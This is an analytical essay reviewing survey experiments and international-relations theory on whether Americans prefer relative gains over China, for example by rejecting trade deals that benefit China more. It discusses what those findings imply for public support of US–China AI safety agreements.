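# Do people prefer to hold China back even at a cost to themselves? Survey evidence and what it means for AI safety cooperation

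## What it means to prefer a relative gain, and how a survey can detect it

In the study of international relations, a country's absolute gain is how much better or worse off it is than before, whatever other countries get. Its relative gain is its absolute gain minus that of a particular other country. A trade deal that adds $10 billion to the American economy and $20 billion to the Chinese one gives both countries an absolute gain, but it gives the United States a relative loss of $10 billion against China.

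Researchers have used surveys to find out whether people care more about how much their own country gains or how much it gains relative to China. Some have asked about trade. Others have asked whether the United States must stay ahead in artificial intelligence (AI), and whether it should slow down or make agreements with China. The answers matter for AI safety because a safety agreement could be win-win, meaning that both countries gain, but still benefit one more than the other. A public that minds the inequality more than it values the benefit might reject such an agreement. The same public might welcome a win-lose policy, in which one country gains and the other loses.

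### The dispute over states

The distinction between relative and absolute gains comes from an argument among political scientists about why states find it hard to cooperate. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist theorist, argued that states have to watch what their neighbours gain because they live in anarchy, with no authority above them that could protect one from another. He wrote in 1959 that "relative gain is more important than absolute gain" (quoted in Yeung and Quek's 2022 paper, *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*). Liberal theorists were more hopeful, and some suggested that Western European states had stopped arguing over how to divide the gains and begun arguing over how to increase the total. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco replied that the liberals had misread how anarchy affects states, and that at least one of their models simply assumed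 that states look only at their own returns.

Snidal (1991) replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that even if states compare gains, the comparison obstructs cooperation mainly between two states, and the obstruction shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. For example, if a deal gives the United States 10 and China 12, the United States falls 2 behind China but pulls 10 ahead of every country outside the deal. In another reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) doubted that the two schools needed different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's model, states care about relative gains when their circumstances make it dangerous not to. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions did not address the realist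 case and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Snidal replied with an additional proof that the effect weakens as the number of states grows.

Researchers can study whether citizens prefer relative gains by putting the choice to them. Citizens tend to judge a policy partly by what it does for the country as a whole, so it makes sense to ask whether they compare their country's gain with a rival's. States are harder to study because nobody can observe their preferences directly. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay for students, dismisses the whole debate as one about assumptions, which no evidence could settle, and that may be fair for states.

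### A weight on the rival's gain

Snidal expressed the concern as a weight. Ebina (海老名, 2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス*, a Japanese paper on relative gains and the dynamics of international bargaining, restates the formula, which in words is:

value = own gain − r × rival's gain

The relative-gains weight, r, is how much one unit of the rival's gain counts against one unit of one's own. A person with r = 0 cares only about their own country's gain, while a person with r = 1 cares only about the gap between the two countries, so a unit gained by China is exactly as bad as a unit lost at home. Values in between mix the two, since the formula equals (1 − r) × own gain + r × (own gain − rival's gain). The formula also applies to losses, including a shared loss, which harms both rivals, as advanced AI escaping human control would.

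Suppose policy X gives the United States 10 and China 20, while policy Y gives the United States 8 and China nothing. An American with weight r values X at 10 − 20r and Y at 8. They prefer X if r = 0, value the two policies equally if r = 0.1, and prefer Y if r is above 0.1. If r = 1, they value X at −10, which is worse than no policy at all.

The threshold is low because China loses much more than the United States in this example. Moving from X to Y takes 2 from the United States and 20 from China, so a person will prefer Y if they value each unit of Chinese loss at more than a tenth of an American unit. Every choice of this sort has a threshold equal to the American loss divided by the Chinese loss, and a researcher can use several such choices to narrow the range of r. If a policy Z gives the United States 2 and China nothing, it beats X only when r exceeds 0.4. Someone who picks Y over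 X but X over Z therefore has an r between 0.1 and 0.4.

The size of the weight r can determine whether countries cooperate. Suppose two countries can each honour or break an agreement. If both honour it, they get 4 each, and if both break it, they get 2 each. If only one breaks it, that country gets 3 and the other gets 0. With r = 0, neither country has a reason to break an agreement that the other is honouring, because it would get 3 instead of 4. If both weigh relative gains, joint honouring is worth 4 − 4r to each, while breaking the agreement alone is still worth 3 because the other country gets 0. Once r passes 0.25, each country does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, even though both still prefer joint honouring to joint breaking as long as r is below 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. According to Ebina, Snidal found that the standard games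 turn into a prisoner's dilemma only when r is high.

Ebina's simulations support the same conclusion. In them, two governments bargain repeatedly through appointed negotiators. When neither government gives any weight to the other's gain, they come very close to the best available compromise within ten rounds. With a weight of 0.9 they need about a hundred rounds, and with a weight of 1 they never leave the starting point. These results come from one stylised model with the same weight on both sides, but they suggest that a survey which establishes only that this weight, r, is above zero omits most of what a negotiator would want to know.

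### Why anyone would have a positive r

Ebina notes that Snidal's r stands for both the potential threat to a country's security and envy of the other side's success.

The first reason is instrumental, in that a stronger rival may do harm later. Suppose an American expects the United States to lose 0.1 units in some future confrontation for every unit that China gains today. Even if that person cares only about American welfare, they will behave as if r were 0.1. Yeung and Quek therefore class the concern for relative gains as a form of egoism. They also cite Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield's finding that free trade has been more common within military alliances than across them, as one would expect if states worry mainly about enriching those who might one day fight them.

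The second reason is that some people want their country to be ahead for its own sake, and would mind a Chinese lead even if China could never use it against them.

Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, used this distinction to argue against Grieco, who had claimed that any account of what a state wants must include a term for relative gains. Powell objected that only some models need the term. If a model fully describes the future danger, the state can care only about absolute gains, and its attention to the rival's gain follows from the model. The term is then a "reduced form", a shorthand for a longer calculation.

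The two reasons call for different remedies. Inspections, or a military balance that makes attack hopeless, ought to lower an instrumental r because they lower the expected harm, but they would do little about an intrinsic one. To tell the reasons apart, a researcher can keep the gains the same and change the rival, say from China to a close ally. If the concern disappears when the ally gains, it was probably about danger, though dislike of China would produce the same pattern.

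An other-regarding preference works against the desire for a relative gain. It means caring about what happens to other people, including foreigners, for their own sake. A person may want the United States to come out ahead and also not want Chinese families to suffer for it. A survey measures the balance of the two motives, so a result near zero can mean that people are indifferent to what China gets, or that they have two strong feelings that cancel out.

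### What four kinds of question can show

The simplest approach is to ask people how important a goal is, such as keeping the United States ahead of China in AI. This measures how widely people approve of the goal, but it does not measure r, because respondents do not have to give anything up and can call every goal very important.

The idea of a lead also creates a difficulty, because a person who refuses to let China lead may be guarding an absolute interest. Suppose a respondent thinks leading in AI would be worth 10 to the United States in jobs, profits and military security, and coming second would be worth 4. That respondent would want to lead even with r = 0, and just as much if the runner-up were Canada, so the answer would sound like rivalry even though no rivalry was involved.

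Also, only one country can hold first place. The essay for students compares this kind of bargaining to dividing a dollar, where a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. If the two shares must add up to 100, the value of a division is own share − r × (100 − own share), which rises with one's own share for every r from 0 to 1. People with no interest in the rival's share and people obsessed with it will therefore give the same answer. Some respondents hold a zero-sum belief about nearly everything between the two countries, meaning they think that whatever one side gains the other must lose. This is an opinion about how the world works, and someone who holds it may answer like a person with a high r without wishing to see China do badly.

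Trade-off questions make respondents choose between two goods, such as safety rules and a lead over China. They are an improvement because they name what respondents would have to give up, and they show which good people put first when they cannot have both. But pollsters rarely say how much of each good is at stake, so respondents fill in the amounts themselves. One respondent may choose the lead because second place looks ruinous for the United States, and another because they cannot bear the thought of China in first place. A researcher can work out r from these choices only by knowing how much each respondent thought the two options were worth.

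A survey experiment can remove that ambiguity. The researcher gives randomly chosen groups different texts. One group might read that a policy benefits both countries, and another that it benefits both countries but China more. The stated benefit to the United States is the same in both texts, so if the second group likes the policy less, the reason is China's larger gain. Yeung and Quek used this comparison in their trade experiment. It can show whether the weight on the rival's gain is positive on average, and whether it is larger for China than for another country. It cannot measure r, because the outcome is a drop on a scale of support, and because no respondent has to accept a smaller American gain to hold China back. It also cannot separate the instrumental reason from the intrinsic one, since respondents may still imagine what China will do with its gains.

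Questions that state how much a country would lose by hurting its rival come closest to the formula. The choice between X and Y specifies a loss for China and the loss the United States would accept to cause it, so each answer places r above or below a known threshold. But the numbers are hypothetical and the country bears the loss, so respondents give up no money of their own by choosing Y. Respondents may also distrust the figures, and anyone who doesn't believe that Y would hurt the United States will choose it at any positive r.

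### Random assignment and probability samples

Survey researchers use chance for two purposes. One is random assignment, which decides which text each respondent reads. If a computer assigns each person at random, and there are enough people, the groups will be similar in age, party, feelings about China and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance can explain, the text must have caused the difference.

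In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster draws addresses at random from a national list, so the answers can represent the whole country. Many online surveys rely on volunteers instead. Pollsters weight the volunteers' answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. This helps, but people who sign up for surveys may still differ from their neighbours in ways that weighting can't correct. An experiment on volunteers can give good evidence that a sentence about Chinese gains lowers support for a policy, but poor evidence of what share of Americans support it. A single question put to a probability sample can give good evidence of that share, but poor evidence of the sentence's effect.

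Sample size also matters. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a result near 50% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points in either direction. If a survey splits the same people into two groups of 500 to compare two wordings, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 6 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance.

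## Experiments on whether people accept less so that a rival gets less

In 1990 many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Pollsters asked Americans to choose between slower growth in both countries and faster growth in both with Japan ahead. The political economist Robert Reich, later US Secretary of Labor, and the political scientist Michael Mastanduno both reported that most people chose slower growth. On the face of it, these respondents would have given up some American growth to stop Japan from pulling ahead.

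Later writers usually quote this result second-hand, and without the questionnaires it is hard to say how much it proves. Its meaning depends partly on how much growth each country would lose. Suppose the slower path lowers annual growth by one percentage point in the United States and three in Japan. People will choose it if preventing a point of Japanese growth matters to them more than a third as much as gaining a point of American growth. If Japan would lose only 1.5 points, it has to matter more than two-thirds as much. The same majority could therefore reflect mild or very strong concern about Japan.

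Respondents may also have doubted that America would grow faster while Japan raced ahead. Teixeira and Molyneux (1993), in *Economic Nationalism and the Future of American Politics*, reviewed hundreds of survey questions from the period and found that Americans worried about foreign competition mainly because of jobs. In a 1988 survey, nearly nine in ten were concerned about losing American jobs to foreign competition, and almost two-fifths thought it likely or certain that such competition would make the US economy collapse within ten years. Someone who believed that would expect a booming Japan to hurt American workers, even when told that America would grow faster. They might choose slower growth as safer for the United States, even if they placed no weight on Japan's gain.

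Other polls from those years show that Americans were very worried about Japan but not simply hostile to it. The Chicago Council, a foreign-policy research organisation, found in 1990 that strong majorities saw Japan as an unfair trading partner. But in an ABC News poll of the same year, cited by Teixeira and Molyneux, three-quarters of respondents blamed the United States more than other countries for the trade deficit. In a November 1991 poll listed by PollingReport, a website that collects survey results, 77% called Japan an economic threat, but only 8% had unfriendly feelings towards the Japanese people. By November 2016, the share calling Japan an economic threat had fallen to 24%. The 1990 answers may have reflected the worries of that time as much as a lasting preference about rivals.

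### Changing the partner, then changing its gains

In *Motivations for Choice* (2002), Rousseau examined when and how much people care about relative gains. In the trade experiment that Yeung and Quek describe, Rousseau questioned undergraduates at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia. Each person read about a trade agreement that would bring small economic gains to the United States and major gains to Russia, China, Japan or Canada, chosen at random. Respondents were more likely to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

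The American gain was small in every version, so people who looked only at that gain would have supported all four agreements equally. The order of the countries can't simply reflect whether respondents saw them as military friends or foes, because Japan was a military ally of the United States and Russia was the successor to its main Cold War enemy. But every version gave the partner more than the United States, so the experiment can't rule out that respondents who disliked the agreement with Japan would have disliked an equal one just as much, because they objected to Japanese trade practices or to trade with Japan in general.

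Rousseau also found that how much people cared about relative gains depended on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many people followed another rule, such as equity, or switched between rules. For example, someone might compare the two sides' results when there were gains, but consider only their own side's result when there were losses. If that pattern is common, a single weight on relative gains will describe many people badly. Such a person might resent a trade deal that favours China but judge a shared loss only by its effect on their own country.

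Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) wrote twelve sets of hypothetical scenarios, according to Yeung and Quek. The scenarios differed in how much the United States gained relative to its partner, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Americans were most supportive of trade restrictions when the United States suffered a relative loss against a rich enemy. A sizeable proportion judged trade roughly as realist scholars expect states to, despite having no training in the theory, and so thought like "intuitive neorealists".

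That finding suggests that unequal gains bother people most when the country that gains could use them dangerously. It doesn't show whether people would want to make such a country worse off, because the scenarios did not include a policy that helped the United States by hurting its partner.

Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) told a national sample of Americans about a trade policy that would create jobs in the United States. The number of American jobs was the same in every version, but the partner country gained jobs in some versions and lost them in others. On average, people supported the policy in both cases and did not like it better when the partner lost jobs, which they should have done if they cared about the gap between the countries.

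Some groups differed from the average. Respondents were more opposed to the version in which both countries gained if they scored high on "social dominance orientation", a preference for some groups to rank above others, or if they held a zero-sum belief about trade and jobs. Both kinds of respondent tended to be Republicans. So some Americans did think less of a policy because it also helped foreigners, but they were too few, or their reaction was too weak, to move the average.

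Yeung and Quek suggest another reason for the flat average. When the partner lost jobs, the United States came out further ahead, but the policy also hurt people. Respondents who liked the first effect and disliked the second might have given the same rating as before. Yeung and Quek also cite earlier research in which merely mentioning job losses greatly shifted opinion on trade, so the losses may have drawn attention away from who was ahead. Both explanations are plausible, but so is the simpler one that most respondents considered only American jobs. Researchers would need to test unequal gains and foreign losses separately to decide between these explanations.

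### The trade-war experiment

Yeung and Quek ran their experiment in August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China. They recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. One might expect hostility to show at that time. In a poll that spring, about half of American adults had an unfavourable view of China and 38% had a favourable one.

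The experiment had eight groups, combining two policies, two partners and two texts. Half the respondents considered a proposal to remove limits on imports, and half a proposal to impose them. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Removing the limits was the win-win policy. Respondents read that it would make the citizens of both countries better off, and about half of them also read that the partner's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. Imposing the limits was the win-lose policy. Respondents read that it would make Americans better off and the partner's citizens worse off, and about half of them also read that the partner's citizens would lose significantly more than Americans gained.

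Everyone then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour), which makes 3 the midpoint. The average ratings were as follows.

| Policy and stated effects | China | Country X |
|---|---|---|
| Remove import limits: both gain | 4.40 | 4.89 |
| Remove import limits: both gain, the partner more | 3.69 | 4.59 |
| Impose import limits: Americans gain, the partner loses | 3.39 | 3.38 |
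| Impose import limits: the partner loses more than Americans gain | 2.82 | 2.58 |

A respondent who cared only about their own country's gain would have ignored the extra sentence in both halves of the experiment. One who also wanted a relative gain would have liked the win-win policy less and the win-lose policy more after reading the sentence. The sentence did make respondents like the win-win policy less, but it did not make them like the win-lose policy more.

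Support for the win-win policy fell by 0.71 points when China was to gain more from it, and by 0.29 points when Country X was. If the sentence had no effect, differences this large would appear by chance about four times in 10,000 for China and one time in twelve for Country X. The share of supporters, meaning everyone who answered 4, 5 or 6, fell by 10.7 percentage points for China and by 5.9 for Country X.

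The extra sentence made the unequal deal with China less popular, but its average rating was 3.69, still above the midpoint. Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so many people must have opposed the deal even though the average rating was favourable.

Yeung and Quek conclude that relative gains mattered particularly when the partner was China. Their figures support this only weakly. Support fell 0.42 points more for the deal with China than for the deal with Country X, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from the group sizes and the spread of answers, is about 0.26. A difference this large would turn up about one time in ten even if respondents reacted to both partners in the same way. The evidence that China's name lowered support by itself is stronger. Before anyone read about unequal gains, the deal with China scored 0.49 points below the deal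 with Country X, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

The design also limits what the fall in support can show. Yeung and Quek told the comparison groups only that both countries would gain, not that they would gain equally, because they worried that mentioning equal gains would make people think about fairness. Some of those respondents may have assumed that China would gain more, in which case the experiment understates the effect. Some who read that China's gains would be "significantly greater" may have inferred that the American gain was small or that American negotiators had done badly, in which case it overstates the effect. No group read that the United States would gain more than China, so the experiment shows that people dislike gaining less than their partner. Yeung and Quek's summary, that people want to gain more, goes slightly beyond this evidence.

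### When the other country loses

The ratings of the import limits are harder to reconcile with a wish to hold China back. When respondents read that Chinese citizens would lose more than Americans would gain, support for the limits fell by 0.57 points, even though this version put the United States further ahead. For Country X, support fell by 0.80 points. Both falls are too large to be easily explained by chance. The share of supporters fell by 8.2 percentage points for China and 14.7 for Country X, though the fall for China is less certain.

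Before the extra sentence, respondents were also no more supportive of limits on China than of limits on an unnamed country (the averages were 3.39 and 3.38). If Americans in this sample had wanted to hurt China in particular, the limits on China should have been more popular, especially given the trade war.

If Americans gain 5 from either policy, while Chinese citizens gain 15 when the United States removes the limits and lose 15 when it imposes them, anyone who gives even a small negative weight to Chinese gains should prefer to impose the limits, because the American gain is the same and China ends up worse off. In the experiment, however, the deal in which both gained had the highest average rating of the four, followed by the deal in which China gained more, the limits that hurt China, and the limits that hurt China most. The gap between the two middle ratings is small enough to be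 chance, but the gap between the deal in which China gained more (3.69) and the most harmful limits (2.82) is too large for that.

One weakness of this comparison is that the policies differ in more than who gains. Some people favour free trade on principle and would always rather remove import limits than impose them. One respondent wrote that business doesn't need government interference. The effect of the extra sentence is better evidence because everyone in that comparison judged the same policy.

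Yeung and Quek also asked respondents to explain their ratings, and analysed the explanations of those who had judged the import limits. They set aside 115 of the 883 answers because they could not interpret them, and sorted the rest by hand. When the stated harm to China was greater than the American gain, the share of answers that expressed concern for other people rose by 16 percentage points, and the share that appealed to American interests fell by the same amount. For Country X, the rise was 13 points and the fall was 16. Most of those who expressed concern for others said that they didn't want to harm foreign citizens or make them suffer. Some wrote about equality or fairness, and a few described themselves as part of a larger world. Two automated analyses, which counted words from set lists, gave similar results.

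The written answers also help rule out a less generous explanation, that respondents opposed the most harmful limits because they feared Chinese retaliation. Respondents did not mention retaliation more often when the harm was greater. Cautious people, who should fear retaliation most, also did not turn against the limits more than others. Yeung and Quek find it harder to rule out that some people were adding up both countries' gains and losses. If Chinese citizens lose more than Americans gain, the policy makes the world as a whole poorer, and someone could oppose it as wasteful without feeling much for the people who lose. Only a few respondents reasoned this way, but all of them had read the extra sentence.

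People may also have given the answer that made them look kind. Yeung and Quek expect concern for others to appear partly because people want to think well of themselves, and refusing to hurt foreigners in an online survey requires no sacrifice. The wording probably encouraged this. Respondents read about the welfare of Chinese citizens, and might have reacted differently to losses suffered by China as a state. In the 1991 poll on Japan, most Americans saw a threat in the country's economy but very few felt unfriendly towards its people, which suggests that the distinction matters. Yeung and Quek recommend a version of the experiment about countries. That version would be more useful for predicting opinion on rivalry in military technology, where news reports usually refer to "China" and seldom to Chinese families.

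### Who reacted, and how far the sample can speak for Americans

Yeung and Quek expected nationalists to react more strongly to China. They asked three-quarters of the sample whether "everyone should support their country even when it is wrong", and counted those who agreed as nationalists. Unequal gains mattered more to them when the partner was China than when it was Country X, and the partner's losses mattered less. Hawks, who favour a tough foreign policy, and Republicans responded similarly.

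This fits Mutz and Kim's finding that the people who objected to foreign gains tended to be Republicans, but in the 2018 experiment other people objected too. After Yeung and Quek excluded Republicans, average support for the win-win deal with China still fell from 4.71 to 4.13 when China was to gain more. That drop of 0.58 points is not much smaller than the 0.71 in the full sample. Democrats and independents also seem to dislike an unequal deal, though they start from a more favourable view of it. Comparisons by nationalism or party are less certain, because each of the eight groups had only 207 to 224 people before it was divided further.

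Mechanical Turk workers are more varied than the student samples used in many older experiments, but they are not a random sample of the country. Yeung and Quek reweighted the workers' answers to match the population on age, gender, education and party, and reached the same conclusions. The level of support is still less certain than the effect of the extra sentence. If the workers liked trade more than other Americans do, they could have rated the unequal deal above the midpoint when the country as a whole would have rated it below.

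### Would Americans pay to hold China back?

None of these experiments asked Americans to accept a loss. Rousseau's respondents considered a small American gain, Mutz and Kim's considered a fixed number of new American jobs, and all eight of Yeung and Quek's groups read that American citizens would be better off. The import limits were described as having no cost to Americans, but in practice such limits can raise prices for consumers and costs for firms that use foreign parts. Support for the limits on China averaged only 3.39 even when they were supposed to benefit Americans, so it would probably be lower if respondents had to weigh a cost.

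The win-win half of the 2018 experiment contains a mild test of sacrifice, because a person who rejects the deal gives up an American gain. Support fell by about 11 percentage points when respondents learned that China would gain more. If those who changed their minds believed what they read, they stopped supporting an American gain because it came with a larger Chinese one. Some may only have moved to the neutral midpoint, so the share who would have rejected the deal for this reason could be smaller. How much they cared about China's gain is also unclear, because respondents read only that it was "significantly greater", which could mean twice the American gain or ten times.

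Giving up a possible gain is also easier than accepting a loss. People who turn down a trade deal keep their jobs and pay the same prices as before, while people who support a costly tariff will pay more in the shops. A majority willing to turn down the deal may therefore not be willing to support the tariff.

To test this directly, researchers could tell three groups that a tariff on Chinese goods would cost the average American household $100, $500 or $1,000 a year, and describe the same loss for China to each group. Support among people who want to hold China back would fall as the cost rose, and the cost at which it fell would indicate how much China's loss was worth to them. The kind of harm to Americans would matter too. Because mentioning job losses can change opinions on trade so much, a tariff that eliminates 50,000 American jobs might lose more support than one that does the same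 economic damage through higher prices.

Majority support for a costly tariff on China could reflect a wish to protect American jobs rather than to hurt China. Americans have long supported protection as a way of saving jobs. In a 1987 survey cited by Teixeira and Molyneux, 52% said that a major reason for the trade deficit was that foreign goods cost less, and most of those people attributed the lower prices to low foreign wages, which Americans tended to regard as unfair competition. A person who thinks this way might pay more for a washing machine because an American made it, and the Chinese manufacturer's loss would be a side effect. Asking another group about the same tariff on Canadian goods would help to separate the two motives, though some of the extra support for the tariff on China might still come from a belief that China trades unfairly.

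The 1990 polls did specify a sacrifice, slower American growth, and they remain the strongest sign that a majority might accept it. But their respondents were choosing between two futures, one of which had Japan ahead, whereas Yeung and Quek's respondents judged a single deal and read nothing to suggest that China would overtake the United States. An American could accept that China gains more from one trade agreement, particularly if the United States stays richer overall, and still give up a lot to avoid second place. That may be why most people reportedly chose slower growth in 1990 while the average respondent in 2018 still leaned towards the unequal deal, though the rival, the samples and the period were also different.

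These experiments suggest that a minority of Americans want to hurt China at America's expense in ordinary trade. The average participant disliked gaining less than China, but not enough to oppose the deal, and liked a policy less when it did China more damage. The evidence that people would sacrifice more comes from second-hand reports about a different rival and from a question in which the rival was about to take the lead.

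## Why people mind when China gains more

A person might have several reasons for turning against a trade deal after learning that China will gain more from it. They might fear what a richer China could do to the United States. They might care a lot about American workers and hardly at all about Chinese ones. They might think the terms are unfair, or assume that any gain for China is a loss for the United States. Researchers have run experiments relevant to all four explanations, but only some of the experiments name China.

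### Fear of losing power

International relations theorists have long expected conflict when a rising country catches up with the leading one, because the leading country fears losing its privileges. In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) tested whether ordinary citizens share this fear by surveying 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese citizens online in the winter of 2020–21. Everyone read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. Some then saw a forecast of the two countries' economic output up to 2030, in which an unnamed partner either overtook their own country or fell further behind it. Others, in both countries, saw a forecast in which China overtook the United States, since a forecast of Chinese decline would have been unrealistic. A comparison group saw no forecast.

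Respondents rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support), with 0 as neutral. The average ratings were roughly as follows.

| Forecast | Americans | Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Unnamed partner overtakes own country | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China overtakes the United States | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A forecast that their own country would pull further ahead made no clear difference in either place.

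Nguyen and colleagues describe the American results as drops in support of 43% and 86%, and the Chinese results as drops of 18% and 28%. These percentages are changes in average ratings, not shares of supporters who changed their minds. The 86% drop is a fall of 0.6 points from an American average of 0.7. The percentage depends partly on how the answers are numbered, because the scale has its zero in the middle. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.7 to 3.1, a drop of 16%. The average American response moved a little more than half the distance between "somewhat support" and "neither support nor oppose", and ended up almost exactly neutral. The average Chinese response moved at most about a fifth of the distance between those two answers.

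The fall in support among Americans is still large for such a short text, and half of it appeared when the partner country was unnamed. About 18% of Americans who read about an unnamed country thought of China anyway, but leaving them out hardly changed the results. Lost local jobs can't be the whole reason either. The reaction was strongest in areas with many Chinese imports, but it was strong elsewhere too. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally to being overtaken by an unnamed country. When the country was China, Republican support fell by 0.9 points and Democratic support by less.

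The Chinese results are harder to explain by fear of losing power. Chinese respondents who read that China was overtaking the United States should have felt secure, but they were the least supportive group in the Chinese survey. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the name of the United States put them off, given the tensions at the time. China's name could have had the same effect on Americans. Every American group that judged an agreement with China also read that China would overtake the United States, so we can't tell how much of the 0.6-point fall was due to the forecast and how much to the name. *Trade as a Foreign Policy Issue*, a study of attitudes to trade with particular countries, similarly argues that opinions about trading with China need to be compared with opinions about trading with other countries.

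The researchers excluded the 27% of American and 8% of Chinese respondents who answered "don't know". If the forecasts changed who gave that answer, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable.

### Does the forecast work through expected losses?

None of the forecasts mentioned who would gain more from the agreement. To find out why the forecasts lowered support, Nguyen and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of a text's effect passes through a particular belief. Before rating the agreement, respondents said whether they expected their country to gain or lose from the international order over the next ten years. The analysis combines an estimate of how much the forecast changed this expectation with an estimate of how much support for the agreement varied with it among people who read the same forecast. In the United States, the expectation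 accounted for an estimated 97% of the difference in support between people who had read about decline and people who had read about a rise, compared with 63% in China.

The second estimate is weaker because the researchers assigned the forecasts at random but could not assign the expectations. Trusting people, for instance, may both expect their country to do well and like trade agreements. An effect of trust would then look like an effect of expectations. Statisticians call the assumption that no such hidden trait distorts the result "sequential ignorability". Nguyen and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to this assumption and judged them robust, but such a check can't prove that the assumption holds. A forecast of decline may also change several beliefs, such as how dangerous the other country seems, and the analysis measured only one.

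Even at face value, the 97% does not show that Americans wanted to stay ahead for its own sake. Respondents were asked whether the United States would gain or lose, which is about absolute gains. If nearly all the effect passed through their answers, their concern was instrumental, because they turned against the agreement expecting a weaker America to be worse off. But the wording is vague, and some respondents may have taken "lose from the international order" to mean losing first place.

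### When trade looks like a security threat

People who fear a rival's power should mind an ally's gains much less. *Public Opinion on Geopolitics and Trade* (Carnegie and Gaikwad, 2022) reports survey experiments in the United States and India in which respondents consistently preferred, by large margins, to trade with allies rather than adversaries. Carnegie and Gaikwad attribute this to negative beliefs about adversaries, which become stronger when people worry that trade will build up an adversary's armed forces. They also found that many people think trade can lead to peace, and that this belief can overcome their reluctance to trade with adversaries. The worry about armed forces is good evidence that people fear an adversary's power, but the negative beliefs may be plain dislike.

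A draft paper, Park and Kinne's *Trading with China, Is It Really a Security Issue?* (2022), reports two experiments on what leads Americans to see trade as a danger. In one, 689 students at a Californian university each read one of four invented news articles about trade with China. The articles described China closing the power gap with the United States, economic harm from trade, warnings from members of Congress, or a government investigation on national security grounds. Students who read about the power gap rated China as more of a military threat (3.79 out of 5) than the other groups did (3.59 to 3.67). If the articles had no effect, a difference of that size between the power-gap group and the rest would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence. But the students who read about the power gap were also the least supportive of containing China by military means.

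In the other experiment, 439 students read about trade with China, trade with Canada, or neither. The articles about China did not raise China's threat rating, perhaps because it was already high. The articles about Canada raised Canada's rating from 1.30 to 1.58, whether they discussed national security or only economic harm. Students probably did not come to see Canada as a military danger from reading a news article, so when people call a trading partner a threat, they may partly mean that trade with it seems bad for the economy. Both samples were small and overwhelmingly Democratic, so the ratings are a poor guide to what most Americans think.

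### Loyalty to one's own country

People may value compatriots' jobs more than foreigners' jobs without fearing anyone. Mutz and Lee (2020), in *How Much is One American Worth?*, tried to measure how much more. They surveyed a probability sample of 2,350 Americans in 2013 and, in 2016, a sample of 2,000 Canadians that a polling company had matched to the national population. Respondents read about a trade policy that would create jobs in both countries, create jobs at home and destroy them abroad, or do the reverse. The text also gave a ratio. In one version, 1,000 people in a partner country would gain a job for each American who lost one.

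Canadians liked losing one Canadian job to create about ten abroad roughly as much as gaining one Canadian job while about ten disappeared abroad. If they were adding up jobs, they counted a foreign job as about a tenth of a Canadian one. Americans never liked the two policies equally, even when 1,000 foreign jobs were at stake for each American one.

These exchange rates look more precise than they are. Even when the number of jobs was 1,000 times larger, average support shifted by less than one point on the four-point scale in both countries. Respondents seem to have reacted mostly to which country gained. An American who rejects any policy that eliminates American jobs may not have judged a foreign job to be worth less than a thousandth of an American one.

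People can also be strongly loyal to their own country without wanting to hold a rival back. Someone who counts a foreign job as a tenth of a job at home has a relative-gains weight, r, of −0.1, because a foreigner's gain still counts as a small good. Stronger loyalty can raise r to zero but not above it, because r is positive only when a foreigner's gain counts as bad. Mutz and Lee found that Americans' average support for a policy that created American jobs was about the same whether the partner country gained or lost jobs, which is similar to what Mutz and Kim had found earlier. Canadians preferred the version in which both countries gained. On this measure, the average American's r was close to zero and the average Canadian's was a little below it.

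The American average combines the answers of people who see trade as a competition and people who don't. Two to three months before the experiment, Mutz and Lee had asked participants what trade does to jobs at home and abroad. About half of Americans, and 27% of Canadians, said that it reduced jobs at home and increased them abroad. Americans who held this zero-sum belief liked the policy slightly less when both countries gained than when only the United States did. Other Americans preferred the policy from which both gained. Americans who scored high on social dominance orientation were more favourable than others to the policy that cost foreign jobs and less favourable to the one that helped both countries. Republicans and men also preferred the partner country to lose.

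Mutz and Lee conclude that for such people the satisfaction of winning outweighs the desire for jobs. But the United States gained the same number of jobs in both versions, so respondents did not have to give up any jobs to enjoy a win. People who think trade moves jobs from one country to another may also have doubted that a policy could create jobs in both. They generally recalled afterwards who had gained jobs in the text, but they could remember the claim without believing it. The researchers also measured people's beliefs about competition rather than changing them, so something else that goes along with those beliefs could explain the difference.

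The partner country in these experiments was unnamed, and respondents pictured very different ones. One wrote about children in poor countries without enough food or clean water. Others thought that foreign countries could look after themselves. Americans who had China in mind might have been less generous than the respondent who wrote about poor children. Loyalty to their own country also can't explain why Yeung and Quek's respondents preferred a deal with an unnamed country to the same deal with China, since both are foreign. Something about China in particular must bother Americans, such as its power, its trade practices or its government.

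### Minding an unfair share

People can also object to an unequal deal because it seems unfair. They might judge fairness by equality, where both countries gain the same amount, or by equity, where each gains in proportion to what it contributes. If China opened its market much more than the United States did, a deal that gave China the larger gain might still be equitable.

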